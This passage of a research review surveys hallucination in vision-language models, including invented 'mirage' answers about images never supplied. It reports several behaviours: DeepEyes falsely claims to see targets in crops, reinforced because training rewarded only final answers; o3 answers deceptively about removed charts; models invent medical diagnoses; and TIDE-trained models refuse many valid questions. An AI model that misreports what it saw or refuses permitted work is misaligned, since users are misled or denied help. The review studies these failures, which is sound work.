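
Ocean-R1-3B has a slightly higher RH-AUC than ThinkLite-VL-7B, even though ThinkLite was 10.5 points more accurate on perception and 4.8 points more accurate on reasoning. RH-AUC is therefore a poor guide to which model to use. It is more useful for judging how steeply one ability declines as the other improves.

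Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the two trained in both stages wrote the longest perception answers and had the lowest perception accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that imitating written solutions teaches a rigid style with redundant steps. In their example, OpenVLThinker concluded after its reasoning that a shoe was already tied. Two models are too few to establish this explanation, especially as their training data also differed. The amount of data seems to matter less than its type. MM-R1 scored 0.57 after training on about 6,000 mathematical examples, while R1-OneVision scored 0.46 after training on about 157,000.

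### Inventions in associative steps

Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, examined which parts of the reasoning contain the errors. They mainly studied R1-OneVision-7B, which has the lowest perception accuracy of the models its size in the table above. GPT-5 sorted R1-OneVision-7B's reasoning into normal steps and associative ones, in which the model moves from what it sees to related ideas, and three graduate-level annotators checked the labels. The associative steps, which the researchers call divergent thinking, had about five times the hallucination rate of normal steps.

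This resembles the finding in *Mirage in the Eyes* that captions become less reliable as they move from description to inference. The labels may exaggerate the difference, though, because a sentence about something that isn't in the picture looks associative, and the annotators may have labelled some hallucinations as associative for that reason.

Across captions, the hallucination rate in the reasoning also predicted the rate in the answer, with a correlation above 0.96. Of the attention the model gave to the image and its own reasoning while writing its answer, less than 4 percent went to the image. Ma and colleagues conclude that hallucinations start in the reasoning and pass from there into the answer.

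This is likely for captions, where the answer largely restates the reasoning. But a cluttered photograph would cause errors in both the reasoning and the answer even if neither influenced the other. Low attention to the image is harmless if the reasoning has already described the image correctly. A more direct test would be to replace an object in the reasoning that isn't in the image with one that is, and see whether the answer changes.

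### Penalising words that no part of the image supports

Ma and colleagues then looked for a way to detect associative steps without human labels. They took the final vector of each visual token and converted it into probabilities for all the words in the vocabulary. For a word $y$, this gives one probability $p_i(y)$ for each of the $m$ visual tokens, which indicates how strongly that part of the image suggests the word. Their score, visual entropy, is

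$$E(y) = -\frac{1}{\log m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(y) \log p_i(y).$$

The score is low if the support for a word comes from a small region and high if it is spread over the whole image. With four visual tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 0.12, while four probabilities of 0.25 give 1.

In these examples the probabilities add up to 1, but the published formula does not require this. If all visual tokens gave a word almost no probability, its score would therefore be close to 0, like the score of a word that one region clearly shows. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 first would avoid this problem. A high score is also not always a bad sign, since half the picture may support "sky", and "because" does not describe anything visible.

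Still, the score separated the two kinds of step well in the labelled examples. The repair uses this score while the model writes. If the next word scores above 0.5, the repair multiplies the probability of every candidate word by $e^{-\alpha E(y)}$, where $E(y)$ is the candidate's score and $\alpha = 0.75$. For example, if the model gives "ball" a probability of 0.55 and "grass" 0.40, with scores of 1 and 0.12, the adjusted values are 0.26 and 0.37, so the model writes "grass". Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the penalty can at most roughly halve a word's probability, so a word more than 2.1 times as likely as any alternative always remains the top choice.

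The table gives results before and after the change, in percent. Lower is better for captions.

| Model | Captions with an absent object | POPE accuracy, adversarial | MathVista accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT-3B | 23.8 → 16.0 | 77.5 → 79.8 | 59.8 → 60.9 |
| PixelReasoner-7B | 22.0 → 15.4 | 82.3 → 84.3 | 62.6 → 64.0 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | 23.2 → 15.8 | 78.5 → 81.6 | 64.1 → 65.0 |

The gains on POPE and MathVista suggest that the change did no general damage, though the caption scores alone do not show whether the models named fewer real objects. On PixelReasoner, applying the penalty to the entire reasoning worked almost as well for captions (16.1 percent) but lowered MathVista accuracy to 61.4. Applying it only to normal steps did almost nothing (21.8 percent). This is only weak evidence that normal steps are harmless, because words in those steps have low scores and so receive a small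 penalty.

### Gains on counterfactual images

If longer reasoning generally made models rely more on learned priors, it should hurt performance most on pictures that contradict those priors, but the results on such pictures mostly show the opposite.

In CounterCount, the test of altered part counts, Alzahrani and colleagues turned on reasoning in four open models that can answer with or without it. On average, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 3.8 points on multiple-choice questions and 4.6 points when the models had to supply the number. The share of answers giving the usual count fell by 3.2 and 4.1 points. Some of the change could be due to chance, since the results come from a single run, or to how the models chose words, since they sampled them when reasoning but otherwise always took the most probable one.

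Chen and colleagues found larger gains with CDH-Bench, the matched pairs of ordinary and altered scenes. They compared the Instruct version of Qwen3-VL, which answers directly, with the Thinking version, which reasons first. For multiple-choice questions about altered images, the table shows the percentage each version answered correctly and the percentage for which it gave the usual answer, calculated from the published rates.

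| Size | Instruct, correct | Thinking, correct | Instruct, usual answer | Thinking, usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 32.0 | 48.3 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| 4B | 34.3 | 47.3 | 55.7 | 44.3 |
| 8B | 42.0 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 44.7 |
| 32B | 46.0 | 60.5 | 45.7 | 32.8 |

The Thinking version was more accurate at every size. It also did better on yes-or-no questions about altered images, though by less than a point at 32 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues note that the usual answer did not consistently make up a smaller share of the errors; at 8 billion parameters, its share rose from 79 to 89 percent. But the usual answer made up a smaller share of all answers at every size.

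Written reasoning does not always involve a real check. When shown a hand with six fingers, the smallest Thinking model wrote that it would count, reported five fingers on each hand and answered accordingly. The word "count" in a model's reasoning is no evidence that the model distinguished the individual fingers.

Results on VLMBias, the test with the five-legged animals, are more mixed. Vo and colleagues grouped the answers of three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Grok-4, by the number of reasoning tokens. Accuracy on a subset of the questions rose to about 40 percent as reasoning got longer, then fell. The share of answers giving the usual count fell throughout.

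The models chose how long to reason, so the decline in accuracy does not show that reasoning for too long caused errors. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 60 percent right, but uses 5,000 on hard ones and gets 10 percent right. Accuracy would fall with length even if every extra token helped. The steady fall in usual answers is more informative. It suggests that with longer reasoning the models moved away from the learned prior but often failed to find the right count, as one would expect if the visual evidence was weak.

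Reasoning helped much more on some subjects than others. On altered chess and xiangqi positions, the three reasoning models in the main VLMBias comparison scored between 27 and 44 percent, while the two that answered directly scored about 9 percent. On the other six subjects, the reasoning models averaged 15.0 percent and the direct-answering models 16.3 percent. A model can compare a chessboard square by square with the known starting position, but it has no similar list to check when looking for an extra leg on an animal.

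### Training, length or task

The conflicting studies made different comparisons. CounterCount tested the same model with reasoning on and off, so differences in training cannot explain the gain it found. Chen and colleagues compared two versions from the same developer, which differ in both training and reasoning length. Liu and colleagues compared base models with reasoning models that other groups had built from them, often using small and specialised training sets. The simplest reading is that some of this additional training weakened perception, while reasoning itself can help or harm.

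The effect probably also depends on the task. Reconsidering a first impression is riskier than keeping it on an ordinary photograph, where the model is usually right at first. On a counterfactual image, the first impression is often wrong, so almost any change has some chance of helping. OODBench's results fit this idea, since asking for step-by-step reasoning helped two models on unusual photographs but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary ones by 14 points. However, the Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL also did better than the Instruct versions on CDH-Bench's ordinary images, by 1 to 19 points on multiple-choice questions, so good training can apparently prevent this loss of accuracy.

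Liu and colleagues attribute the effect to a shift in attention. The reasoning models they tested put less attention on visual tokens than the base models did, particularly in the deeper layers, and more on the user's instructions. When they lengthened the reasoning, both shifts grew. Accumulating text would shrink the image's share of attention anyway, but it would also shrink the instructions' share, so it doesn't explain why that share rose.

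Neither observation shows that the shift caused the errors. The method used to lengthen the reasoning changed the model's vectors in every layer, which could have altered attention and accuracy separately. Changing attention directly, as in the experiments on image sinks and on the altered parts in CounterCount, has had modest effects at best. When Ma and colleagues raised attention to the image during PixelReasoner's associative steps, the share of captions that mention an absent object fell from 22.0 to 19.6 percent, while their own penalty on words reduced it to 15.4 percent. Neglect of the image may therefore contribute to these errors, but it looks like a minor cause.

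### Finding what two scenes have in common

Some questions require a model to combine several impressions. *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) introduced Common-O Bench to test this. Each of its roughly 10,500 questions shows two scenes containing three to seven objects, such as a pen, a ball and a coffee mug, and asks which of the listed objects appear in both. The researchers took or generated all the pictures themselves, so no model could have seen them in training.

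They also asked the models about each object in a single image. Most models did well on these questions but poorly on the comparisons. GPT-4o, the best model tested, got 35 percent of the comparisons exactly right, and the reasoning models did worse. In 53 percent of cases, models named at least one object that the scenes did not share, and in 23 percent they named two or more. On a harder set with 8 to 16 objects per scene, no model got more than about 1 percent right.

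As with ContraSense, the scoring makes the drop look steeper than the loss of ability, because an answer counts only if the whole list is right. A model that judged each object correctly 75 percent of the time, independently of the others, would get 13 percent of 7-object lists right and 1 percent of 16-object lists.

The hallucination rate also mixes two kinds of error, because it counts every object the model names that isn't in both pictures. If a mug is in only one picture and the model lists it, the mug counts as a hallucination, although the model did see it and failed to keep track of which picture it was in. Ross and colleagues found that accuracy was lower when the shared objects resembled one another, and they suspect that models rely on which objects usually occur together. Confusion between similar objects would also lower accuracy in these cases.

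Ross and colleagues compared two model families and found that reasoning did not consistently improve comparisons between scenes, although the reasoning model LlamaV-o1 recognised objects in single images slightly better than Llama 3.2 (77 against 73 percent). Models trained on several images at once were about three times as accurate as those without such training, which supports the view that suitable training matters more than the number of reasoning steps. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

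### Looking at the image again

If reasoning moves away from the image, one remedy is to give the model more visual input as it reasons. Several recent models can crop a region of the image while reasoning and receive an enlarged view of it as new visual tokens. In VLMBias, o4-mini's accuracy kept rising with the time it spent using such tools. But it used them on only 29.66 percent of the questions, and its overall accuracy rose only from 23.18 to 25.08 percent.

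Wang, Peng and colleagues (*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, 2026) tested whether the enlarged views affect the answers. They ran six models with and without cropping, then secretly replaced every requested crop with a random part of the same picture. The table gives percent accuracy on V*, the test of small details in large photographs.

| Model | No cropping | Requested crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
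| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| PixelReasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 |

For DeepEyes, the crops made no difference. Mini-o3 and the two Qwen models did use them. When a crop didn't show the requested content, they often detected this and requested another. In 50 to 85 percent of cases they reached the limit on requests. Forcing them to answer at that point recovered some but not all of the lost accuracy, so part of the collapse came from never giving an answer, and the rest probably came from missing or misleading evidence.

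The researchers also measured how much a single crop changed the margin, meaning the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong option. In DeepEyes, the margin grew by 0.41 on average after the requested crop and by 0.36 after a random one, so most of the gain did not depend on what the crop showed. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 0.20 and 0.00. Even that model often cropped without need, since the margin was already above 0.95 in 64 percent of its requests.

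A model may describe its crops without using them. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, replaced the first crop with one that either contained the object in question or didn't, then checked what the model wrote next. FaithTwI is their own model, and the figures are percentages.

| Model | Claimed to see an absent object | Denied an object that was there |
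|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8 | 1.6 |
| PixelReasoner | 56.9 | 2.3 |
| CodeV | 0.7 | 87.9 |
| FaithTwI | 2.2 | 8.7 |

In one example, the researchers replaced the crop with a random or black image, and PixelReasoner and DeepEyes still reported the target in it. Both answered the question correctly, presumably from the full picture, which they still had. CodeV made the opposite error, although its training had rewarded it for zooming in on the right region. Choosing the right region and reading it correctly are evidently separate skills. Other systems use a separate object detector for the search, and *Global Context or Local Detail?* (2026) points out that they fail when the detector is wrong.

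Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training to see how the false claims developed. During training, the model's accuracy on V* without cropping rose from 71.9 to 83.3 percent, while the rate at which its output described the target as visible in a crop that lacked it rose from 51.7 to 100 percent. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers, which the model could increasingly produce without the crop, so false statements about the crop did not reduce its reward.

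Their remedy is to train on questions for which the crop is useful. At intervals, they test the current model on each question with and without a correct crop, and keep the question only if the crop raises accuracy by a set margin. They also reward the model for answering correctly without cropping when it doesn't need to crop. Finally, they add pictures with the target hidden, where the right response is to say that the question has no answer.

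This training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on V* from 78.5 to 90.1 percent. On HaloQuest, a hallucination test, FaithTwI scored 70.7 percent and CodeV 62.2. Part of the improvement in honesty about crops may come from the pictures with hidden targets, which directly teach the model to report that something is missing. When FaithTwI chose its own crops and missed the target, it still claimed to see the target 18.2 percent of the time.

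## Answers about images that were never supplied

PixelReasoner and DeepEyes sometimes reported an object in a black crop, but they could still use the full photograph to answer. A model given no image has only the text of the question. A question with no image is further from the model's training than OODBench's unusual photographs are, because training examples nearly always pair a question with the image it is about.

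*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no image attached. The paper calls an answer a mirage if it describes the missing image without expressing doubt. The right response is to point out that there is no image.

### What models describe when there is no image

Phantom-0, the test Asadi and colleagues built, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories that range from brain scans to birds and licence plates. The models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages (answers that describe an image that was never supplied) more than 60 percent of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number, BYR 3342, and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide,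 GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with anatomical detail that fit the tissue it named.

GPT-5 classified the responses only by whether they mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. All other responses counted as mirages, so the rate may include some bare answers that don't describe an image.

Ordinary instructions made the problem worse. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most produced mirages 90 to 100 percent of the time. The companies' chat applications acknowledged missing images more often than the same models did through the programming interface, but this advantage disappeared when the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1". The failure is partly excusable because the line was false, but real software could make the same mistake if it reports an attachment that failed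 to upload.

The researchers used a similar false line to study medical mirages. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a heart trace, a pathology slide and a skin mole, 200 times each, with no image supplied. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most frequent single outcomes, but diseases taken together were more common, including heart attacks, melanoma and other cancers that would call for urgent action.

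This skew could do harm, but it's unclear how general it is. The researchers tested one model, and asking for a "final diagnosis" encourages it to name a disease. In Phantom-0, GPT-5 reported that a chest X-ray was normal when that image hadn't been supplied either.

Other tests have produced very different rates. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on science questions without the accompanying images. The models pointed out the missing evidence and withheld an answer in only 9.2 percent of 31,248 cases. In 2025, OpenAI removed the charts from a set of chart questions. Its reasoning model o3 answered deceptively 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the reasoning version of GPT-5. During GPT-5's training, OpenAI had removed images from some requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't answer.

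Later versions lost much of this improvement. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate of 34 percent for GPT-5.1 and 89 percent for GPT-5.2 when prompts had strict output rules, such as giving only an integer. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over declining to answer. This can only be part of the cause, because the rate also rose between the two versions, from 34 to 54 percent, when the output rules were looser.

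### High scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images or video frames from six widely used tests. Four models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) kept on average 70 to 80 percent of the accuracy they had with images. The share ranged from 60 to 99 percent on individual tests and was highest on medical ones.

Some of the retained accuracy is luck. If a model scores 75 percent with images, random guessing without them would keep a third of that score on four-option questions and two thirds on yes-or-no questions. The prompts also named the test, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the two tests where the researchers checked this. Most prompts told the model that it must select an answer, so a model that noticed the missing image had little opportunity to say so. The scores are therefore better evidence that the answers can be predicted without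 the images than that the models failed to notice the images were missing.

Asadi and colleagues write that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them. Their counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on two tests, unless the counts come from a different run. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test, the model answered 32 percent of questions correctly without images and 69 percent with them, a gain of 37 points.

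A text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters was trained on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray test, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average.

The model must have learned patterns in how the test's questions and answers were written, which the radiologists had no chance to study. This is strong evidence that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't establish skill at reading X-rays. The result doesn't show that the multimodal models relied on the same patterns, since they didn't have this training.

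### Answering as if an image were present

To find questions that can be answered without the image, test developers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out and not mentioning it. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three tests when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university subjects, its accuracy was lower with the instruction in 23 subjects, higher in 5 and equal in 2.

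They suggest that the model works in two ways. When it guesses, it relies on obvious clues, such as an implausible answer option. When it behaves as if an image were present, it constructs an imaginary scene and so picks up subtler patterns in the question.

Simpler explanations could account for the results. Telling a model that the image is missing may make it more hesitant, and the instruction also asked for a written reason, which changes the form of the answer. The study tested only one model and didn't examine its internal state. Whatever the cause, asking a model to guess will miss some of the questions it can answer without an image.

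Asadi and colleagues therefore propose a different filter, B-Clean. They run every model in the comparison without images and remove each question that at least one model answers correctly. They then test the models with images on the remaining questions. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after this filtering.

| Test | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
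| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

B-Clean removed about three quarters of each test, but many of those questions may have been sound. If three models guess at random among four options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.75³, or 58 percent, of the questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah et al., 2026) applied the same rule with five models and other questions. It flagged 61 percent of the multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 70 percent expected from independent random guesses. One of the five models often returned nothing, which lowered the count. Among open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rare, the rule flagged 17.5 percent.

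The filter also leaves unusually hard questions. It keeps only those that every model answered incorrectly without the image, so the wording of many probably suggests a wrong option. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 percent on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20 percent expected from random guessing among five options. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on two tests, but the final gaps were only 1 to 2 points on about 500 questions. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

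### Why training leaves room for mirages

Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation based on what training rewards. Write $Q$ for the question, $V$ for the image and $A$ for the answer. Training lowers the model's average loss, $-\log p(A \mid Q, V)$. The lowest possible loss for a model that uses the image is the entropy $H(A \mid Q, V)$. For a model that ignores the image, it is $H(A \mid Q)$. The difference is the conditional mutual information,

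$$I(A; V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V),$$

which measures how much the image reveals about the answer once the question is known.

Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question, so a model that reads it correctly can reach a loss of zero, and the text alone makes "yes" 90 percent likely. A model that ignores the image then has a loss of 0.15 bits when the answer is "yes" and 3.32 bits when it is "no", or 0.47 bits on average. If the text makes both answers equally likely, a model that ignores the image has a loss of 1 bit.

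Predictable questions therefore weaken the incentive to use the image but don't remove it, because a loss of 0.47 bits is large enough that training should normally reduce it. Ahmed and colleagues add that the language model is trained extensively on text before it receives any images, which favours answers based on text. The benefit of adding images also varied across the ten subject areas in their study, with gains in the average accuracy of five models ranging from 1 point (MedXpertQA-MM) to 77 points (questions about documents).

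The other half of the explanation applies even to a model that uses every valid image well. If training contains only questions with the right image, the loss never depends directly on what the model does with a missing or wrong one. Ahmed and colleagues assume that the model fills this gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\, \hat{p}(v \mid q)\, dv.$$

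Here $\varnothing$ stands for the missing image and $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ for how likely image $v$ is, given the question. Suppose melanoma appears in 60 percent of the images that the model learned to associate with a request to diagnose a mole. The model would then give "melanoma" a probability of about 60 percent, and if it always chose the most probable answer, it would diagnose melanoma every time. This could explain the skew towards disease, since people often collect medical images because they show something wrong.

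However, the averaging is an assumption, and no experiment in the study measured it directly. Some developers also do supervise answers to questions with missing images, as OpenAI did when training GPT-5.

### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues used their explanation to design a two-stage training method, TIDE. In theory, its contrast stage scores each candidate image $v$ by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer compared with no image:

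$$s(v) = \log p(a \mid q, v) - \log p(a \mid q, \varnothing).$$

An InfoNCE loss then rewards the model for giving the right image a higher score than $K - 1$ wrong ones. A model that ignores images gives them all the same score, so its loss is $\log K$, or 2.3 bits for five images. Ahmed and colleagues prove that no such model can minimise the combination of this loss and the ordinary loss, provided the image carries some information about the answer.

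The theorem is less useful than it sounds. Under that condition, a model that ignores images already exceeds the minimum ordinary loss by $I(A;V \mid Q)$. The contrast increases the penalty but excludes no further models. It also does not determine how a model should respond when an image is missing, because the term for $\varnothing$ is the same for every candidate and cancels out. As a check, the researchers trained a model with this loss, and its mirage rate stayed near the original level.

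The actual method uses a different loss. It compares the question's vector with the vectors of five candidate sets of images, using cosine similarity, and doesn't use the answer. The theorem doesn't apply to this stage, which adjusts only the projector.

The refusal stage uses 3,000 questions, each paired with four images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray), and a wrong one of a different kind. The model learns to answer when the image is right and to decline in the other three cases. Training changes only small sets of weights added to the language model.

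TIDE was tested on 1,000 other questions with ten open models and 15 training runs. Here the mirage rate is the share of black and wrong images that a model treated as the right one. It fell in every run, from a range of 45.0–88.2 percent to a range of 2.9–18.1 percent. The table shows averages, in percent, over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage, black image | 73.9 | 0.4 |
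| Mirage, wrong image of a different kind | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Mirage, wrong image of the same kind | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| False refusal, right image | 2.6 | 14.8 |

Most of the remaining errors involve wrong images of the same kind. A model can reject a black image without considering the question, but to reject another patient's X-ray it has to check whether the details fit the question. Some of these errors may be scoring mistakes. Human reviewers confirmed only about 60 percent of the mirages that the GPT-5.5 judge flagged, and two reviewers disagreed on 46 of 140 same-kind cases.

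Training also causes the model to refuse some questions about valid images. The four Qwen runs differed only in their random starting conditions, yet their false refusal rates ranged from 3.5 to 25.0 percent. One run of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate, 2.9 percent, but it refused 44.3 percent of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9 to 35.9 percent.

For Qwen, the runs with the fewest mirages had the most false refusals, so much of the variation may come from how readily the model declines to answer. Developers can adjust this after training. In one run, making the first word of a refusal less likely cut false refusals from 29.2 to 10.0 percent but raised the mirage rate from 6.0 to 10.3 percent. Blurring valid images raised false refusals to as much as 63.0 percent, although declining is reasonable if the blur removed the relevant detail.

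### Which part of the training works

Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different examples to find out what the refusal stage needs. The first three columns of figures show mirage rates in percent.

| Training examples | Black | Wrong, same kind | Wrong, different kind | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Right images only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
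| Right and black images | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |
| All four kinds of image | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |

Training only on correct images raised accuracy on questions about valid images from 49.0 to 56.2 percent but made mirages nearly universal. This is stronger evidence that mirages come from missing training examples than that they come from ignoring images. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images did not help, so it seems to need examples in which the image itself is invalid.

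The contrast stage contributed little by comparison. Used alone, it raised Qwen's mirage rate from 45.0 to 72.6 percent. In one direct comparison, the refusal stage alone gave a mirage rate of 6.1 percent and a false refusal rate of 22.2 percent. With both stages, the mirage rate was almost the same, at 6.0 percent, but the false refusal rate was 29.2 percent. The contrast stage may have helped slightly on MMStar, a test built separately from the training data, where the mirage rate fell from 38.0 percent to 7.3 percent with the refusal stage alone and to 5.2 percent with both.

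Prompting the model to abstain takes fewer resources, but it blocks more valid answers. It reduced Qwen's mirage rate to 7.0 percent but caused false refusals on 38.0 percent of valid questions. Ordinary software can catch a missing image. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) proposes substituting a black image, which a simple check of the pixel values rejects before the model answers. This check would not catch a wrong image, such as another patient's X-ray.

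### Signs of a mirage inside the model

*To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) tested whether mirages occur because models fail to detect that an image is blank. It replaced the photographs for 1,000 questions with black images. In each of nine open models, a linear probe on the internal vectors could distinguish black images from real ones at least 99 percent of the time. Yet between 1.1 and 99.4 percent of answers about the black images were made up, depending on the model.

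This is some evidence that the models received a sign that something was wrong. But near-perfect separation is unsurprising, because a black image produces visual tokens very unlike those of a photograph. As Hong and Quan acknowledge, the separation doesn't show that the model uses this difference to produce its answer.

They therefore also measured how the black image changed the model's output probabilities. In 47.8 percent of cases, the probabilities changed substantially and the model declined to answer. In another 28.1 percent, the probabilities also changed, and statements such as "The image is completely black" became more likely, but the model still invented an answer. In 18.6 percent, such statements became more likely, but the probabilities of the answer itself hardly changed. The remaining 5.6 percent showed no clear sign that the model had detected the black image. These shares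 depend on the chosen cut-offs, and other reasonable cut-offs would put the 28.1 percent anywhere from 14.7 to 35.8 percent.

Newer training seems to help with black images. Two Qwen3-VL models declined to answer in 93 to 98 percent of cases, while Pixtral-12B answered in 72 percent. The effect of model size is less clear. Hong and Quan found that answers classed as invented rose from 25.5 percent in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 40.1 percent in the 72-billion-parameter version. Ahmed and colleagues found that the mirage rate fell from 45.0 to 28.1 percent between the same two sizes. The two results are hard to compare because Ahmed and colleagues' rate also covers wrong images, and Hong and Quan ran the larger model in a compressed form.

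A model might also ignore an image it has received. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this in Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "not mirage-like" if the model then expressed uncertainty or said it couldn't answer. The labels are only a rough guide, because a model can read an X-ray correctly and still reach the answer that the text alone suggests.

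The researchers reworded each question several times to find pairs of answers about the same image that had different labels. They then trained linear probes on the models' internal vectors to predict the labels. As a control, they trained a text classifier on only the words of the answers. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score about 50.

| Source of the prediction | VQA-RAD (radiology) | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
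|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, internal vectors | 75.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| Ovis, words only | 61.9 | 57.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen, internal vectors | 72.0 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, words only | 59.1 | 54.8 | 45.5 |

The internal vectors predicted the labels better than the words did, but sometimes only slightly. Accuracy reached 97.4 percent when the probe used the difference between the model's vectors with and without the image. This result is less impressive because the labels also came from comparing those two conditions. No signal appeared in the visual encoder or projector, which was to be expected for the matched pairs, since both questions in a pair use the same image.

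Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages occur either because the model forms a false internal image and answers from it, or because it answers from the text and disregards the image. They expect false images mainly on VQA-RAD, whose questions contain few clues. To measure how much the text helps, they compared the log-probability of the correct answer given the question with its log-probability given only the prompt "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the question changed the log-probability by an average of −0.41 on VQA-RAD, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and 1.20 on MMMU-Pro.

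These figures show that VQA-RAD's wording contains fewer clues, but they don't show that the model forms a false internal image. A further test also failed to support that idea. The researchers trained separate probes on questions that seem to need an image and questions that don't. If these questions produced different kinds of mirage, separating them should have made each kind easier to detect, but accuracy was only 58 to 61 percent. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe the two causes as a hypothesis and their evidence as correlational. If the hypothesis is right, removing clues from the text of a test would not stop mirages based on false internal images.

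### Whether a mirage is a hallucination

Asadi and colleagues treat mirages as a different failure from hallucination. A hallucinating model describes false details in an image it was given, while a model producing a mirage responds as if it had an image when none was supplied. They also note that a mirage can lead to a correct answer.

If cross-modal hallucination means output about an input that the input doesn't support, a detailed description of a missing X-ray plainly qualifies. A bare "yes" is less clear, because the text of the question may support it. A test that measures only accuracy counts a mirage as a success when the answer happens to be right, so developers need to look for mirages separately.

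Training with TIDE greatly reduced mirages but left accuracy on HallusionBench, the test with charts and illusions, almost unchanged (56.2 against 56.7 percent). Reducing mirages therefore doesn't necessarily reduce misreadings of images that were supplied, which is a practical reason to distinguish the two failures.

OpenAI reports its missing-image tests under "deception", which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. The term fits a model that writes "Based on the image provided" when there is no image, at least if the model had detected in its reasoning that the image was missing. It fits less well when a prompt allows only an integer and the model gives one, because the answer doesn't include a claim to have seen a chart.

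## When text or sound contradicts the picture

In practice, a model more often receives an image with misleading text than no image at all. The text might be an outdated caption, an irrelevant search result or the hidden code of a fraudulent web page. These conflicts show how a model weighs one kind of input against another.

### False text beside a clear picture

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten vision-language models 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical diagrams and screenshots of web pages. They added a correct, false or irrelevant text to each question, preceded by a warning that it might contain errors. For most questions, GPT-4o wrote the correct and false texts, and the irrelevant ones came from Wikipedia.

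To measure preference, the researchers used only questions to which a model gave one answer from the image alone and a different one from the text alone. With $p_{\text{txt}}$ for the share of these where the final answer matched the text-only answer, and $p_{\text{img}}$ for the share where it matched the image-only answer,

$$\text{text preference ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{txt}}}{p_{\text{txt}} + p_{\text{img}}}.$$

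If the final answer matches the text in 60 of 100 conflicts, the image in 30 and neither in 10, the ratio is 67 percent. The table shows results, in percent, for eight of the models when the text is false.

| Model | Photo accuracy, no text | Photo accuracy, false text | Text preference, photos | Documents | Mathematics | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 29.1 | 1.0 |
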